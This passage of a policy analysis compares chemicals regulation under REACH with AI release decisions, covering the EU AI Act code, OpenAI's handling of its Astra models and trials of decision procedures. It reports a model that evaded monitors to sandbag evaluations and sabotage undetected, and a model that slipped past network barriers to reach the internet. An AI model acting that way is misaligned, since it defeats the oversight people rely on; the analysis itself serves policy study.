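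The method has a more basic limitation for misuse because, as Levy and Perl acknowledge, it measures accidental failures and excludes deliberate attacks. An attacker searches for inputs that work rather than choosing them at random. Certification is therefore more promising for an automatic braking system, their own test case, than for a chatbot that might help someone make a weapon.

Prior approval would be the strictest option. A medicine cannot go on sale until its maker has convinced an authority that its benefits outweigh its risks. Under a similar rule for AI, a developer would have to make its case to an independent authority, and gaps in the evidence would count against the developer. But clinical trials measure what happens to patients who take a drug as directed, whereas much of the feared harm from AI would come from a few people who misuse it. Approval also takes time. The European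 Commission needed 14.5 months on average to draft an authorisation under REACH. OpenAI released its first model rated High in cybersecurity in February 2026 and its first rated Critical seven months later. An authority as slow as the Commission would still have been reviewing the first model when the second was ready.

The table applies all six rules to one hypothetical system. Without safeguards, the system would raise criminals' chance of success from 1% to 3% and add USD 200 million of harm a year. Safeguards keep 70% of attackers from using it, which reduces the added harm to USD 60 million. A rival's system, already on sale, gives everyone a 2.8% chance of success.

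| Rule | What the developer must show | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Capability threshold | Strong safeguards | Release, if a 70% reduction counts as strong |
| Risk limit of USD 50 million a year | Added harm below the limit | No release |
| Safety case | A convincing argument that the safeguards hold | Depends on the reviewer |
| Comparison with the rival | Little harm beyond what the rival already causes | Release, because it adds only USD 6 million |
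| Statistical certification | A low rate of accidental failure | No answer, because the harm is deliberate |
| Prior approval | Benefits greater than the risk | No release until the authority agrees |

The choice of rule can thus matter more than another round of testing.

### What EU law requires

The EU AI Act places extra duties on companies that provide general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning risk that comes from the abilities of the most advanced models. The law presumes a model poses this risk once its training has used more than 10^25 computing operations. A voluntary code of practice describes one way to comply, but following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance, according to the code's objectives as reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*. Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that companies can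 also comply by other means.

The rules on accepting risk are in the code's safety chapter, which is available in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. A company that signs the code takes these steps:

1. It identifies each systemic risk and estimates the probability and severity of harm. The estimate can be numerical or simply a rating such as "moderate".
2. It defines measurable risk tiers, based mainly on what models can do. At least one tier must lie beyond the current model.
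3. It explains how it uses the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and justifies the method.
4. It applies the method with a safety margin. The margin has to allow for tests that missed an ability, for improvements after the test, and for users who get round the safeguards.
5. It proceeds only if the risks are acceptable. Otherwise it restricts, withholds or withdraws the model, adds safeguards and assesses the risks again.

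Before the company puts the model on the market, it must send a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. In the report, the company has to justify its decision, describe how it made the decision and whether outsiders influenced it, and state the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. This last requirement could be very useful, because the company would have to give something like a break-even value. For example, it might have to write that its conclusion fails if more than 5% of banned users open a new account.

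The safety margin resembles an assessment factor in toxicology, but the code's measure on acceptance sets no default value for it. Each company chooses its own margin and definition of acceptable risk, so two companies with identical models could reach opposite decisions and both follow the code. Under REACH, by contrast, a company may calculate its own risk characterisation ratio (RCR) but cannot decide that a ratio of 3 is acceptable.

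The Commission has been able to enforce the duties since 2 August 2026. According to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), the Commission can demand information, obtain access to a model for testing, require changes, and in serious cases ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* adds that the Commission can fine a company merely for refusing to supply information. However, the AI Office prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues" and to use its formal powers if the dialogues do not resolve its concerns.

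A release needs no prior approval and goes ahead unless the Commission intervenes, and a recall comes too late if the company has published the model's weights. The Commission also needs enough experts to judge a report quickly. The experts who led drafting of the safety chapter wanted 100 people in the AI Office's safety unit, and pay high enough to attract leading specialists. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, a report by the organisation Pour Demain found the planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

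*Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026) concludes that it is still an open question whether and how far the Act covers models that only the developer's own employees use. This gap matters because a dangerous model can cause harm before its release, for example by attacking other computers during training. California's law on frontier AI, by contrast, explicitly requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks from internal use.

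### Who decides, and who has to prove what

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, recommends safeguards. The company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. The developer therefore carries the burden of proof but mostly has to satisfy itself, whereas under REACH the European Commission decides.

The code requires companies to give independent evaluators free access to models on the market, including versions with fewer safeguards. This access improves the evidence for the next decision, but the evaluators cannot veto that decision.

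In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues at the research organisation SaferAI scored the commitments in twelve developers' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted all the best practices found among the twelve would have scored 54%.

All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. Most used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like a pause in development, and often did not make clear who would make the final decision. Seven scored zero on internal audits. Stelling and colleagues conclude that outsiders can rarely use a framework to predict what a company will decide, or to check afterwards whether it did what it committed to. They see the frameworks as more useful for a company's internal work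 than for holding it to account. This is a problem for lawmakers who rely on the frameworks. California can fine a company up to USD 1 million for violating its own framework, which gives companies a reason to write vague ones.

The scores measure written commitments, not safety, so a careless company with a long document could outscore a careful one with a short document. The criteria also come from a proposal that one of the paper's authors helped write, and scoring involved judgement. The ranking is therefore less informative than the finding on risk tolerance, which holds for all twelve companies.

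### How OpenAI decided to release Astra

In July 2025, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a system that operates a computer for its user, as High capability in biology and chemistry. This was a precaution, taken without proof that the system could help a novice make a weapon. A laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues that summer was inconclusive about whether the AI systems of the time helped novices. Precaution was still reasonable, because the burden of safeguards on biology questions is small compared with the harm of a successful attack.

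On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls and extended automatic monitoring to all uses in which the model acts on its own. OpenAI took these steps because it could not show that Astra was below the Critical threshold, which reversed the usual burden of proof.

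The doubt lasted 25 days. In OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, the company concluded that the model had reached the threshold. Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that took control of the computer. It had also found a way to gain full control of a well-protected operating system. OpenAI nevertheless judged that the safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm, on evidence that included the following results:

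| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts to trick the model into forbidden cyber help that it refused | 59% | 91.5% |
| Tests in which the model attacked surrounding systems instead of solving its task | 56% | 0% |

Two days later, OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that a limited set of organisations received the model first and that paying customers were to follow within days. Only a small group of trusted testers could use its most powerful cyber abilities.

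The evidence that Astra was dangerous is more convincing than the evidence that its safeguards were good enough. A working browser attack proves the ability, but a refusal rate of 91.5% leaves 8.5% of attempts for other safeguards to stop, and the post doesn't estimate the remaining harm. The zero in the second row is encouraging but not conclusive. With 100 tests, for example, a model that misbehaves 3% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of passing them all.

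OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), which accompanied the release, also reports a result that weakens the case. Monitors rely partly on a model's written reasoning, and Astra is better than its predecessor at controlling what it writes there. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly in evaluations without being caught, and it sometimes carried out sabotage undetected. OpenAI points out that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to violate restrictions. However, the company was relying more on the model's good behaviour while becoming less able to check it.

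OpenAI's 2025 framework required it to halt development at the Critical level until it had specified suitable safeguards. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 18 August that the company was revising this framework. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and held back larger runs until 28 August, but continued smaller work under stricter controls. An outsider would find it hard to say whether this met the original commitment. Limiting access to the cyber abilities was the soundest part of the decision, because OpenAI can widen access later but cannot undo an attack.

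### Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, and the pressure to continue

By contrast, OpenAI held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. In September 2026 Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release planned for October after the model did not reliably stay within the limits of its tasks in internal tests. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) confirmed in November that the model was being held back because the company needed more time to meet its safety standards. OpenAI had also introduced safety cases, and it now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and from there to customers.

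The decision shows that evaluation results can lead a company to stop a release even when nobody outside it requires this. An accident on 20 September may have made the decision easier. A model in training used a configuration flaw to get past OpenAI's network barriers and reach the internet. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report, OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days.

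In the version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect in February 2026, Anthropic dropped its earlier pledge to pause development whenever safeguards were inadequate. It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. As with comparing systems, the argument is that if a careful company stops alone, a less careful one takes its place. But if every leading company reasons this way, none of them pauses while the race is close, which is when they have the least time for testing.

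In September 2026 Anthropic also found that it had reached one of its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons but not the next, which concerns novel weapons. Evaluators can show that a model has an ability with one convincing demonstration, but to show that it lacks an ability, they have to rule out that better instructions or tools would have brought it out. A safety margin therefore matters most when they conclude that a threshold has not been reached.

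Common rules could ease the competitive problem. An AI-assisted summary, *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), describes a December proposal to require all developers to show adequate safeguards at agreed thresholds before building more capable AI. The first check would assess how well people can monitor a model, but the proposal does not specify where the threshold lies or how to pass it.

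### What a socio-economic analysis would add

The decisions so far have mostly depended on whether the remaining risk is acceptable. An SEA would also estimate what society loses if a developer withholds or restricts a model, and would compare more options than just release and no release. The invented figures below, in millions of USD a year, are for the system in the earlier table.

| Option | Benefits | Added harm | Benefits minus harm |
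|---|---|---|---|
| Public access without safeguards | 600 | 200 | 400 |
| Public access with safeguards | 560 | 60 | 500 |
| Vetted customers only | 250 | 5 | 245 |
| No release | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Safeguards reduce the benefits because they cost money and obstruct honest users. Constantin puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. OpenAI warns that its checks may interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity. It also says that defenders benefit from a model that finds flaws before attackers do. An SEA would have to quantify both the interruptions and the benefit to defenders, but OpenAI gives no figure for either in *Path to Astra*.

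It would also expose one-sided comparisons with rivals. A developer that subtracts the harm from a rival's system should also subtract the benefits customers could get from that system. If the rival's system is almost as capable, the new one may add only USD 6 million of harm, but its benefit might be USD 20 million instead of 560 million, because customers could get most of the benefits from the rival.

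No one in the EU is clearly responsible for estimating the benefits lost when AI is restricted. The code's measure on accepting risk does not mention benefits. The code's recitals require scrutiny in proportion to the risk and encourage safeguards that preserve useful abilities, for instance in biomedical research, but no one has to estimate what would be lost under a restriction. The developer knows its customers best, but it has the same reason to exaggerate the benefits as applicants under REACH. It would be better for the developer to submit the figures and for a body like SEAC to check them, using evidence from hospitals, software maintainers and others who would gain or lose.

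### Weighing benefits when the harm could be extreme

The strongest reason to consider a model's benefits is that delaying its release can also harm people. If a model would help repair a flaw in hospital software, withholding it leaves the hospital exposed for longer. A rule based only on the harm a model could cause would favour withholding every model, because an unreleased model always poses less risk. A deployment decision also implies a judgement about benefits, even if nobody writes it down, as decisions about chemicals do.

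The objection is that a rare catastrophe can outweigh everything that analysts are able to measure. Suppose that an attack made possible by the invented system could cause USD 1 trillion of damage, which the table leaves out. Public access with safeguards is worth USD 255 million a year more than access for vetted customers only (500 − 245). The advantage disappears if public access raises the yearly chance of such an attack by

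255 million / 1 trillion = 0.0255%, or about 1 in 3,900

No evaluation can distinguish a 1 in 2,000 chance of harm from a 1 in 10,000 chance, although the first would favour vetted access and the second public access. Some losses are irreversible, and the victims of an attack may never have used the system. Analysts can estimate subscription revenue to within a few per cent, so benefits may look more certain than harms and receive too much weight.

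These are good reasons not to base the decision on the total alone, but they don't justify leaving benefits out. A regulator could first set a limit on the chance of extreme harm, then compare benefits only among the options that experts believe stay below it. The experts would still have to guess, but they can use the break-even value to see which guess matters. The calculation also shows that restricting the invented system to vetted customers for six months while testing continues would cost about USD 128 million, which may be acceptable for better evidence on a trillion-dollar risk.

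### The charge that demands for evidence delay action

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that regulators who insist on strong evidence before acting will systematically neglect some risks. Companies hold much of the evidence and publish it selectively. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on what went wrong when its Bing Chat threatened users in 2023. Effects on society are harder to study than benchmark scores, and a record without accidents can mislead. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986, but nine successes in a row are consistent with a failure rate as high as 28% at the usual 95% confidence level.

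Casper and colleagues also point to the tobacco and fossil fuel industries, which called for more research in order to postpone regulation. Like the late lessons about chemicals, that history justifies suspicion but does not show how often calls for more evidence were mistaken.

Their practical conclusion is stronger. They distinguish rules on what developers may do from rules on how they do it, such as documentation and reporting duties. A lack of evidence is a reason to adopt the second kind, because these rules produce the missing information. The people they criticise might accept much of this. Bommasani and colleagues, whom they quote, demand a high standard of evidence only for "highly committal policy". It is sensible to require stronger evidence for more costly rules. If a rule would prevent USD 10 billion of harm should a suspected risk be real, a reporting duty that costs USD 1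 million is worthwhile when the probability that the risk is real is 0.01%, while a ban that costs USD 500 million needs a probability of 5%. In practice a reporting duty prevents less harm than a ban, so the difference is smaller, but the ban still needs stronger evidence.

### The charge that precaution has no limit

Critics of precaution reply that anyone can imagine a catastrophe that nobody can rule out. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, quoted by Casper and colleagues, consider it meaningless to estimate the probability of a disaster from human-level AI because there are "no past data to calibrate our predictions". On this view, regulators could use such estimates to justify any restriction. Governor Gavin Newsom of California made a related argument when he vetoed an AI safety bill and called for rules based on empirical evidence.

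The criticism is fair to make of a rule that bans whatever nobody has proved safe, because a developer can never completely rule out that a model has a dangerous ability, so "cannot rule out" would eventually apply to every model. It is less fair to the August decision on Astra, which followed new test results and concerned a defined ability that OpenAI could keep testing for. EU law likewise requires scientific evidence of a danger before an authority relies on precaution.

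A company or regulator that restricts a model as a precaution should name the result that prompted the restriction, the test whose result could lift it, and a deadline for running that test. If no result could lift the restriction, it is a permanent ban and requires stronger evidence than a precaution does.

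## Trying out a decision procedure on test cases

A rule for imposing or lifting a restriction can seem workable until officials apply it to a real case and cannot reach a decision. In a dry run, people work through the procedure on a real or invented case without legal effect, so the authority can find problems before anyone's health or business depends on the outcome. For example, there may be too little evidence to finish the procedure, or two groups may draw opposite conclusions from the same file.

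Regulators already use validation studies to test whether a method measures what it should, for example whether several laboratories get the same result from a cell test and whether that result agrees with animal data. These studies do not test the procedure for making a decision. The ETEAM project's exercise with different users of exposure models came close to a trial of a decision procedure, but the users only had to estimate exposure, not decide whether the workplace was safe.

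A method can pass validation and still be of little use for a decision. A reproducible test on liver cells does not help a regulator who is mainly worried about nerve damage. A crude exposure model may be good enough if every plausible estimate leads to the same decision.

### How to set up a dry run

A reasonable design has six steps:

1. The organisers choose the cases. Some should have a known outcome, so that the organisers can check the decisions. Others should be open, because substances with a known outcome usually have more data than the rest.
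2. They withhold some of the data. They might remove the 90-day study from a file, for instance, and leave a read-across argument and a few cell tests.
3. They fix the decision rule in writing, including what happens if a team cannot decide. Otherwise a team can adjust the rule to reach the result it prefers.
4. They give the same files to separate teams that do not talk to each other.
5. Each team that gets stuck writes down which missing item stopped it.
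6. The organisers compare the teams' decisions with each other and, where the outcome is known, with the decision that the full data would support.

Suppose two teams work through 40 invented substances. The table shows how many substances fall into each combination of decisions.

| | Team B restricts | Team B permits | Team B cannot decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team A restricts | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| Team A permits | 2 | 12 | 2 |
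| Team A cannot decide | 2 | 3 | 5 |

Both teams reach a decision on 25 of the 40 substances and agree on 20 of those 25 (80%), which is half of all the cases. They disagree on the other 5, so the outcome depends on which team gets the file. For the remaining 15, at least one team cannot decide.

Some agreement also arises by chance. Given how often each team chose each answer, they would match on about 35% of the substances even if they decided at random. They actually match on 25 of 40, or 62.5%, counting the five on which both got stuck. A common measure, Cohen's kappa, gives the share of the possible improvement over chance that the teams achieved:

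(0.625 − 0.35) / (1 − 0.35) = about 0.42

Two teams can agree and both be wrong, for example if they rely on the same misleading read-across argument, so some of the test cases need a known outcome.

### A registration for nanosilver

The Dutch National Institute for Public Health and the Environment (RIVM) carried out an early exercise of this kind with a single substance. In *Nanomaterials under REACH. Nanosilver as a case study*, Pronk, Wijnhoven and colleagues (2009) worked through a hypothetical registration of nanosilver to see whether REACH could establish the safe use of nanomaterials, which are substances whose particles measure less than 100 nanometres in at least one dimension.

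Nanosilver was hard to assess because REACH did not define a nanomaterial and nobody knew which unit to use for harmfulness and exposure. The standard information was not enough to assess the hazard or the exposure, or to describe the particles properly, so an assessor could not tell how closely nanosilver resembled ordinary silver. It was also unclear whether the usual extrapolation methods and protective measures, developed for other materials, would work for nanomaterials.

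Measuring dose by mass can reverse the conclusion about risk. If a company replaces round particles 100 nanometres wide with particles 10 nanometres wide, the same mass has ten times the surface area and contains a thousand times as many particles. If the harm depends on surface area, a DNEL in milligrams from a study of the larger particles is ten times too high for the smaller ones. An RCR calculated as 0.4 should then be 4, which is above the threshold of 1.

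Most of these gaps appear only when someone tries to complete the whole assessment, so a validation study of a single test method would not have revealed them. Pronk and colleagues proposed a minimum set of information for every nanomaterial, whatever the tonnage.

The gap turned out to be real. The Netherlands took up silver for substance evaluation in 2014, and RIVM's own REACH office did the work. As a result, ECHA required every company that had registered silver to determine whether its dossier covered nanoforms, since only the company could know the size of its particles. According to ECHA's *Substance Evaluation Conclusion document* (2018), ECHA made that request in July 2016, almost seven years after RIVM's report, and the evaluation ended in November 2018.

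The nanosilver exercise tested both measurement and whether the required evidence was enough for a risk assessment. The evidence was not enough. The exercise did not include a decision to permit or restrict nanosilver, and it could not show whether a second team would have got stuck at the same points.

### Three products in the NANoREG project

*Case study summary report including feasibility check of the proposed answers* (Mattsson and Simkó, 2016) describes three case studies that used real products in NANoREG, an EU-funded research project on the safety of nanomaterials. One examined whether nano-sized titanium dioxide leaks from the coating of glass vials for medicines. Another looked at what happens to carbon nanotubes and graphene when people handle and process old batteries. The third estimated workers' exposure during the production of ceramic parts for air purifiers.

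In each study, researchers were to map the product's life from manufacture to disposal, identify where people or the environment might be exposed, and carry out experiments where necessary. The project aimed to use the results to answer a list of questions from regulators. The studies tested whether researchers could produce the evidence, but no one had to decide whether a product should be on the market.

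Mattsson and Simkó report that the procedure worked well with minor adjustments, but that three studies are too few to judge it. They are right to be cautious, since even an unreliable procedure can easily work well in three cases.

The maker of the glass vials shared its knowledge readily and found the results helpful, but few other companies wanted to take part. Mattsson and Simkó do not know why, but suggest that trade secrets or cost may have played a role. They also found that the vial study needed more resources than planned and was too small for firm statistical conclusions. An authority that wants to try out a decision procedure on companies' data should expect similar problems.

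Chiu's case studies for the OECD have a similar limit. They showed where economists lack usable data, but no committee had to make a decision.

### The essential-use concept

The largest trials so far concern the essential-use concept, which is not yet part of REACH. Under this rule, a very harmful substance may stay in use only where society needs that use and has no acceptable alternative. The idea comes from the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. In 1992 its member countries agreed that a use is essential only if it is necessary for health or safety, or critical for the functioning of society, and if there is no technically and economically feasible alternative that is acceptable for health and the environment.

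The European Commission announced in 2020 that it wanted to apply the concept to chemicals law, and published guiding criteria in 2024. An assessor has to answer three questions:

- Does the product need the substance's technical function to do its job?
- Is the use necessary for health or safety, or critical for the functioning of society?
- Are there safer alternatives that perform well enough?

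The concept is attractive when nobody can derive a dose-response relationship, because its three questions don't require an estimate of the risk. It also differs from the socio-economic route because lost jobs and profits do not make a use essential. The main worry is that words such as "critical" are too vague for officials to apply consistently, which can be checked by trying the procedure on test cases.

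### Sorting 100 past uses

Borchert, Figuière and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying non-essential uses to phase out substances of very high concern*, applied the essential-use concept to past applications for authorisation. From 454 applications in ECHA's database, they kept those with a substitution plan because they expected these to contain the best information. After removing unfinished and withdrawn cases and merging similar ones, they had 100 uses of 11 substances. They used a consultancy's draft of the criteria, which differs little from the Commission's final version. They assumed that no applicant had a ready alternative, so they tested only whether society needs each use.

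| Category | Uses | Tonnes a year | Share of tonnage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essential | 55 | 1,132 | 12% |
| Non-essential | 10 | 950 | 10% |
| Too complex to classify | 35 | 7,685 | 79% |

The non-essential uses were easy to recognise. Eight involved chromium trioxide for decorative plastic car parts, such as grilles and brand labels, and two involved sodium dichromate for dyeing textiles, mainly wool, in black and other dark colours. Most of the 55 essential uses were medical. Two related groups of detergents, OPnEO and NPnEO, accounted for 48 of them. Companies use these detergents in diagnostic tests and to produce medicines and vaccines.

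The procedure was difficult to apply to the complex cases. Some combined essential and non-essential uses. Chromium plating on a bathroom tap has the essential function of keeping nickel out of drinking water, but it also makes the tap shiny, which is not essential. The same application might also cover perfume caps and coffee machines. A maker of tin-plated steel sold about half of it for food packaging and a little for paint and aerosol cans, so its use was at most partly essential. In other cases the criteria were unclear. Borchert and colleagues could not decide whether society depends on chromium-plated printing cylinders, which print newspapers, food labels and gift wrap. They had the same difficulty with chainsaws that stay sharp for longer.

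The procedure leaves about a third of the uses undecided, and these account for almost four fifths of the tonnage. The result therefore depends mostly on how undecided cases are treated. If the applicant has to prove that a use is essential, 45 of the 100 uses fail, accounting for 88% of the tonnage. If the authority has to prove that a use is non-essential, ten uses fail, accounting for 10% of the tonnage. Anyone who wants to write the concept into law should first settle who has the burden of proof, since this matters far more than the exact wording of the criteria.

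This trial did test at least half of a decision. But the study gives only one classification for each use, so it does not show whether different groups would agree. Some of the uses classified as essential look open to dispute. For example, gas heat pumps that need chromates to prevent corrosion qualified because they emit less carbon dioxide than ordinary heating, but a second team might have objected that homes can be heated with low emissions in other ways.

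### Deciding the microplastics restriction again

In a companion study, *Data Requirements for Implementing the “Essential-Use” Concept in Chemical Legislation*, Figuière, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined whether authorities already collect the information they would need to apply the concept. They first reviewed SEAC's reasons for past derogations. Of 184 derogations that SEAC recommended, 66 rested on at least one of the three essential-use questions, including nine that rested on all three. Another 93 had purely technical reasons, such as the use being subject to another law, and the concept would probably not change those. It might change the remaining 25 (about 14%), which SEAC had justified by a negligible risk or by costs that exceeded the risk.

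Figuière and colleagues conclude from this record that SEAC may be able to judge whether a use is essential. That seems generous, because SEAC did not address all three questions in 175 of the 184 cases, so we cannot tell from the record whether it would have found the answers.

Their second exercise is better evidence. They reassessed 23 uses covered by the restriction on intentionally added microplastics, using the information SEAC had at the time, and report a conclusion for 19. Medical devices were the main obstacle, because the dossier did not explain well enough what the microplastics did in them. Cosmetics would have lost their derogations. So would the capsules that make laundry smell fresh for longer, because clothes get clean without them. Of the 24 derogations SEAC had recommended, 17 would have been kept.

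The dossier was less complete than the figure of 19 suggests. Figuière and colleagues also list nine uses for which they could not answer one of the questions, so they reached at least five of their 19 conclusions with a question unanswered. Such a conclusion can be legitimate, since a use with a safer alternative fails whatever its purpose. But the dossier also lacked a proper assessment of whether the alternatives were safer.

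The two studies share some researchers but differ in tone. Figuière and colleagues see no need for drastic changes in the data that authorities collect, while Borchert and colleagues want guidance for applicants and more information about final products. The type of file probably explains much of the difference. The microplastics dossier went through uses product by product, whereas a single application for authorisation could cover everything that a group of platers might coat. The dossier had the same weakness in its broader categories. Paints, for example, included both decorative paint and road markings, which matter for safety.

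Since the chromium trioxide ruling, the Commission has required applicants to describe each use more precisely. Repeating the trial with applications from after the ruling would show whether this has reduced the number of complex cases.

### Learning on real applications

A dry run would have been particularly useful before RAC and SEAC received their first applications for authorisation, because the two committees had to handle each file in parallel under a new procedure. Little is public about whether they held one. ECHA's *General Report 2011* (2012) describes new formats, guidance documents and internal procedures for the committees. ECHA's *General Report 2012* adds a seminar for potential applicants, a workshop on socio-economic analysis and the analysis of alternatives, and the first information meeting with a company that planned to apply. The sections on authorisation mention no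 dry run, though the committees could have held one without announcing it.

In a presentation to stakeholders, ECHA called the start of authorisation a "learning by doing" phase. Real cases are useful to learn from because the applicants have real interests and submit real data, but the first applicants and their workers suffer the consequences of any mistakes. A rehearsal could have revealed problems such as the dispute about the word "proportional" in the 2014 DEHP opinion. If ECHA had asked Commission officials and members of Parliament to read a mock opinion, somebody might well have objected to the word.

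In 2012, ECHA published a worked example for companies' own assessments, an illustrative chemical safety report that addressed common shortcomings. A worked example shows what a good file looks like, but its author can make sure that no important data are missing.

### Joint tests, example safety cases and sandboxes for AI

Government institutes have practised testing AI systems more than making the decisions that follow. In November 2024, institutes from the United States, Britain and Singapore tested the same model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, to compare their methods. They tested its general knowledge, its tendency to invent facts and its performance in several languages, and found that small differences in method could affect the scores. The exercise covered only measurement, and the institutes did not have to say whether the model, which was already public, should be released.

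Example safety cases come closer to a decision. Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute and Redwood Research have sketched one for an invented AI agent that works inside its developer's company and might try to smuggle out confidential data. They argue that the company can use the agent safely, based on tests in which a team tries to make the agent succeed in smuggling out data. The example shows which claims a developer would have to support. But like ECHA's model report, it is a worked example, and no independent panel had to accept or reject the argument.

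The EU AI Act also provides for regulatory sandboxes, an idea that began in financial regulation. In a sandbox, a company develops and tests a new AI system for a limited time under an authority's supervision. For a program that ranks job applicants, for example, the company and the authority could work out which measure of fairness to use and what records an auditor would need. At the end, the authority writes an exit report, which other authorities must take into account when they check whether the system complies with the law.

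A sandbox tests measurement and part of a decision, because officials have to apply legal requirements to a real product. The tests may involve real people and the company remains liable for harm, so a sandbox is not strictly a dry run. The sandbox's report is not a permit, and a second authority does not normally judge the same system independently. Firms apply for a place, so the cases are not a random sample. Close cooperation may also make officials more sympathetic to the companies they supervise.

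It would not be difficult to rehearse a release decision. Several panels could apply the same rule to the same test results, each choosing between release, restricted access and no release. METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol would make a good test case. If panels that see only the standard estimate decide differently from panels that see all three, the rule's outcome depends on how evaluators score cheating, and the people who wrote the rule need to specify which estimate to use.

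### How far a rehearsal resembles the real thing

People behave differently in a trial because nothing is at stake. Borchert and colleagues point out that applicants would probably argue harder that their uses are essential if the law required it. A maker of chrome-plated car parts might claim that durable parts reduce waste, and some applicants have already made similar arguments about durability. The ten uses that clearly failed in the trial might then become complex cases. Officials also find it easier to refuse an imaginary application than to close a real plant. One remedy is to have another team argue for the company and to let that team see the decision rule in advance.

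The choice of cases can also determine the result, even if nobody intends it to. OPnEO made up 42 of the 100 uses that Borchert and colleagues sorted, and 39 of those were essential. Without this one substance, the picture changes considerably:

| Category | All 100 uses | The 58 uses without OPnEO |
|---|---|---|
| Essential | 55% | 28% |
| Non-essential | 10% | 17% |
| Too complex to classify | 35% | 55% |

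Both columns are correct, but an authority that expects mostly applications for chromium should prepare for the second, in which more than half of the uses cannot be classified. Organisers can limit this problem by drawing cases at random within groups of similar substances and reporting the results for each group.

Knowledge of the real outcome is harder to remove. When Figuière and colleagues reworked the decision on the microplastics restriction, they assumed that alternatives existed wherever SEAC had given some other reason for a derogation. Their decisions therefore depended partly on SEAC's, so the agreement on 17 of 24 derogations is weaker evidence than agreement from a team that had never seen SEAC's opinion. Hiding a substance's name does not always help, because an experienced toxicologist may recognise DEHP from the rat data alone.

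The best test cases are those whose outcome does not exist yet. When ECHA requires a company to carry out a missing test, the result can take years to arrive. In the meantime, two groups of experts could each write down what they would decide without the study, then decide again once it arrives. If they rarely change their decisions, the authority could have acted earlier, whereas frequent changes are evidence that the test was worth waiting for.
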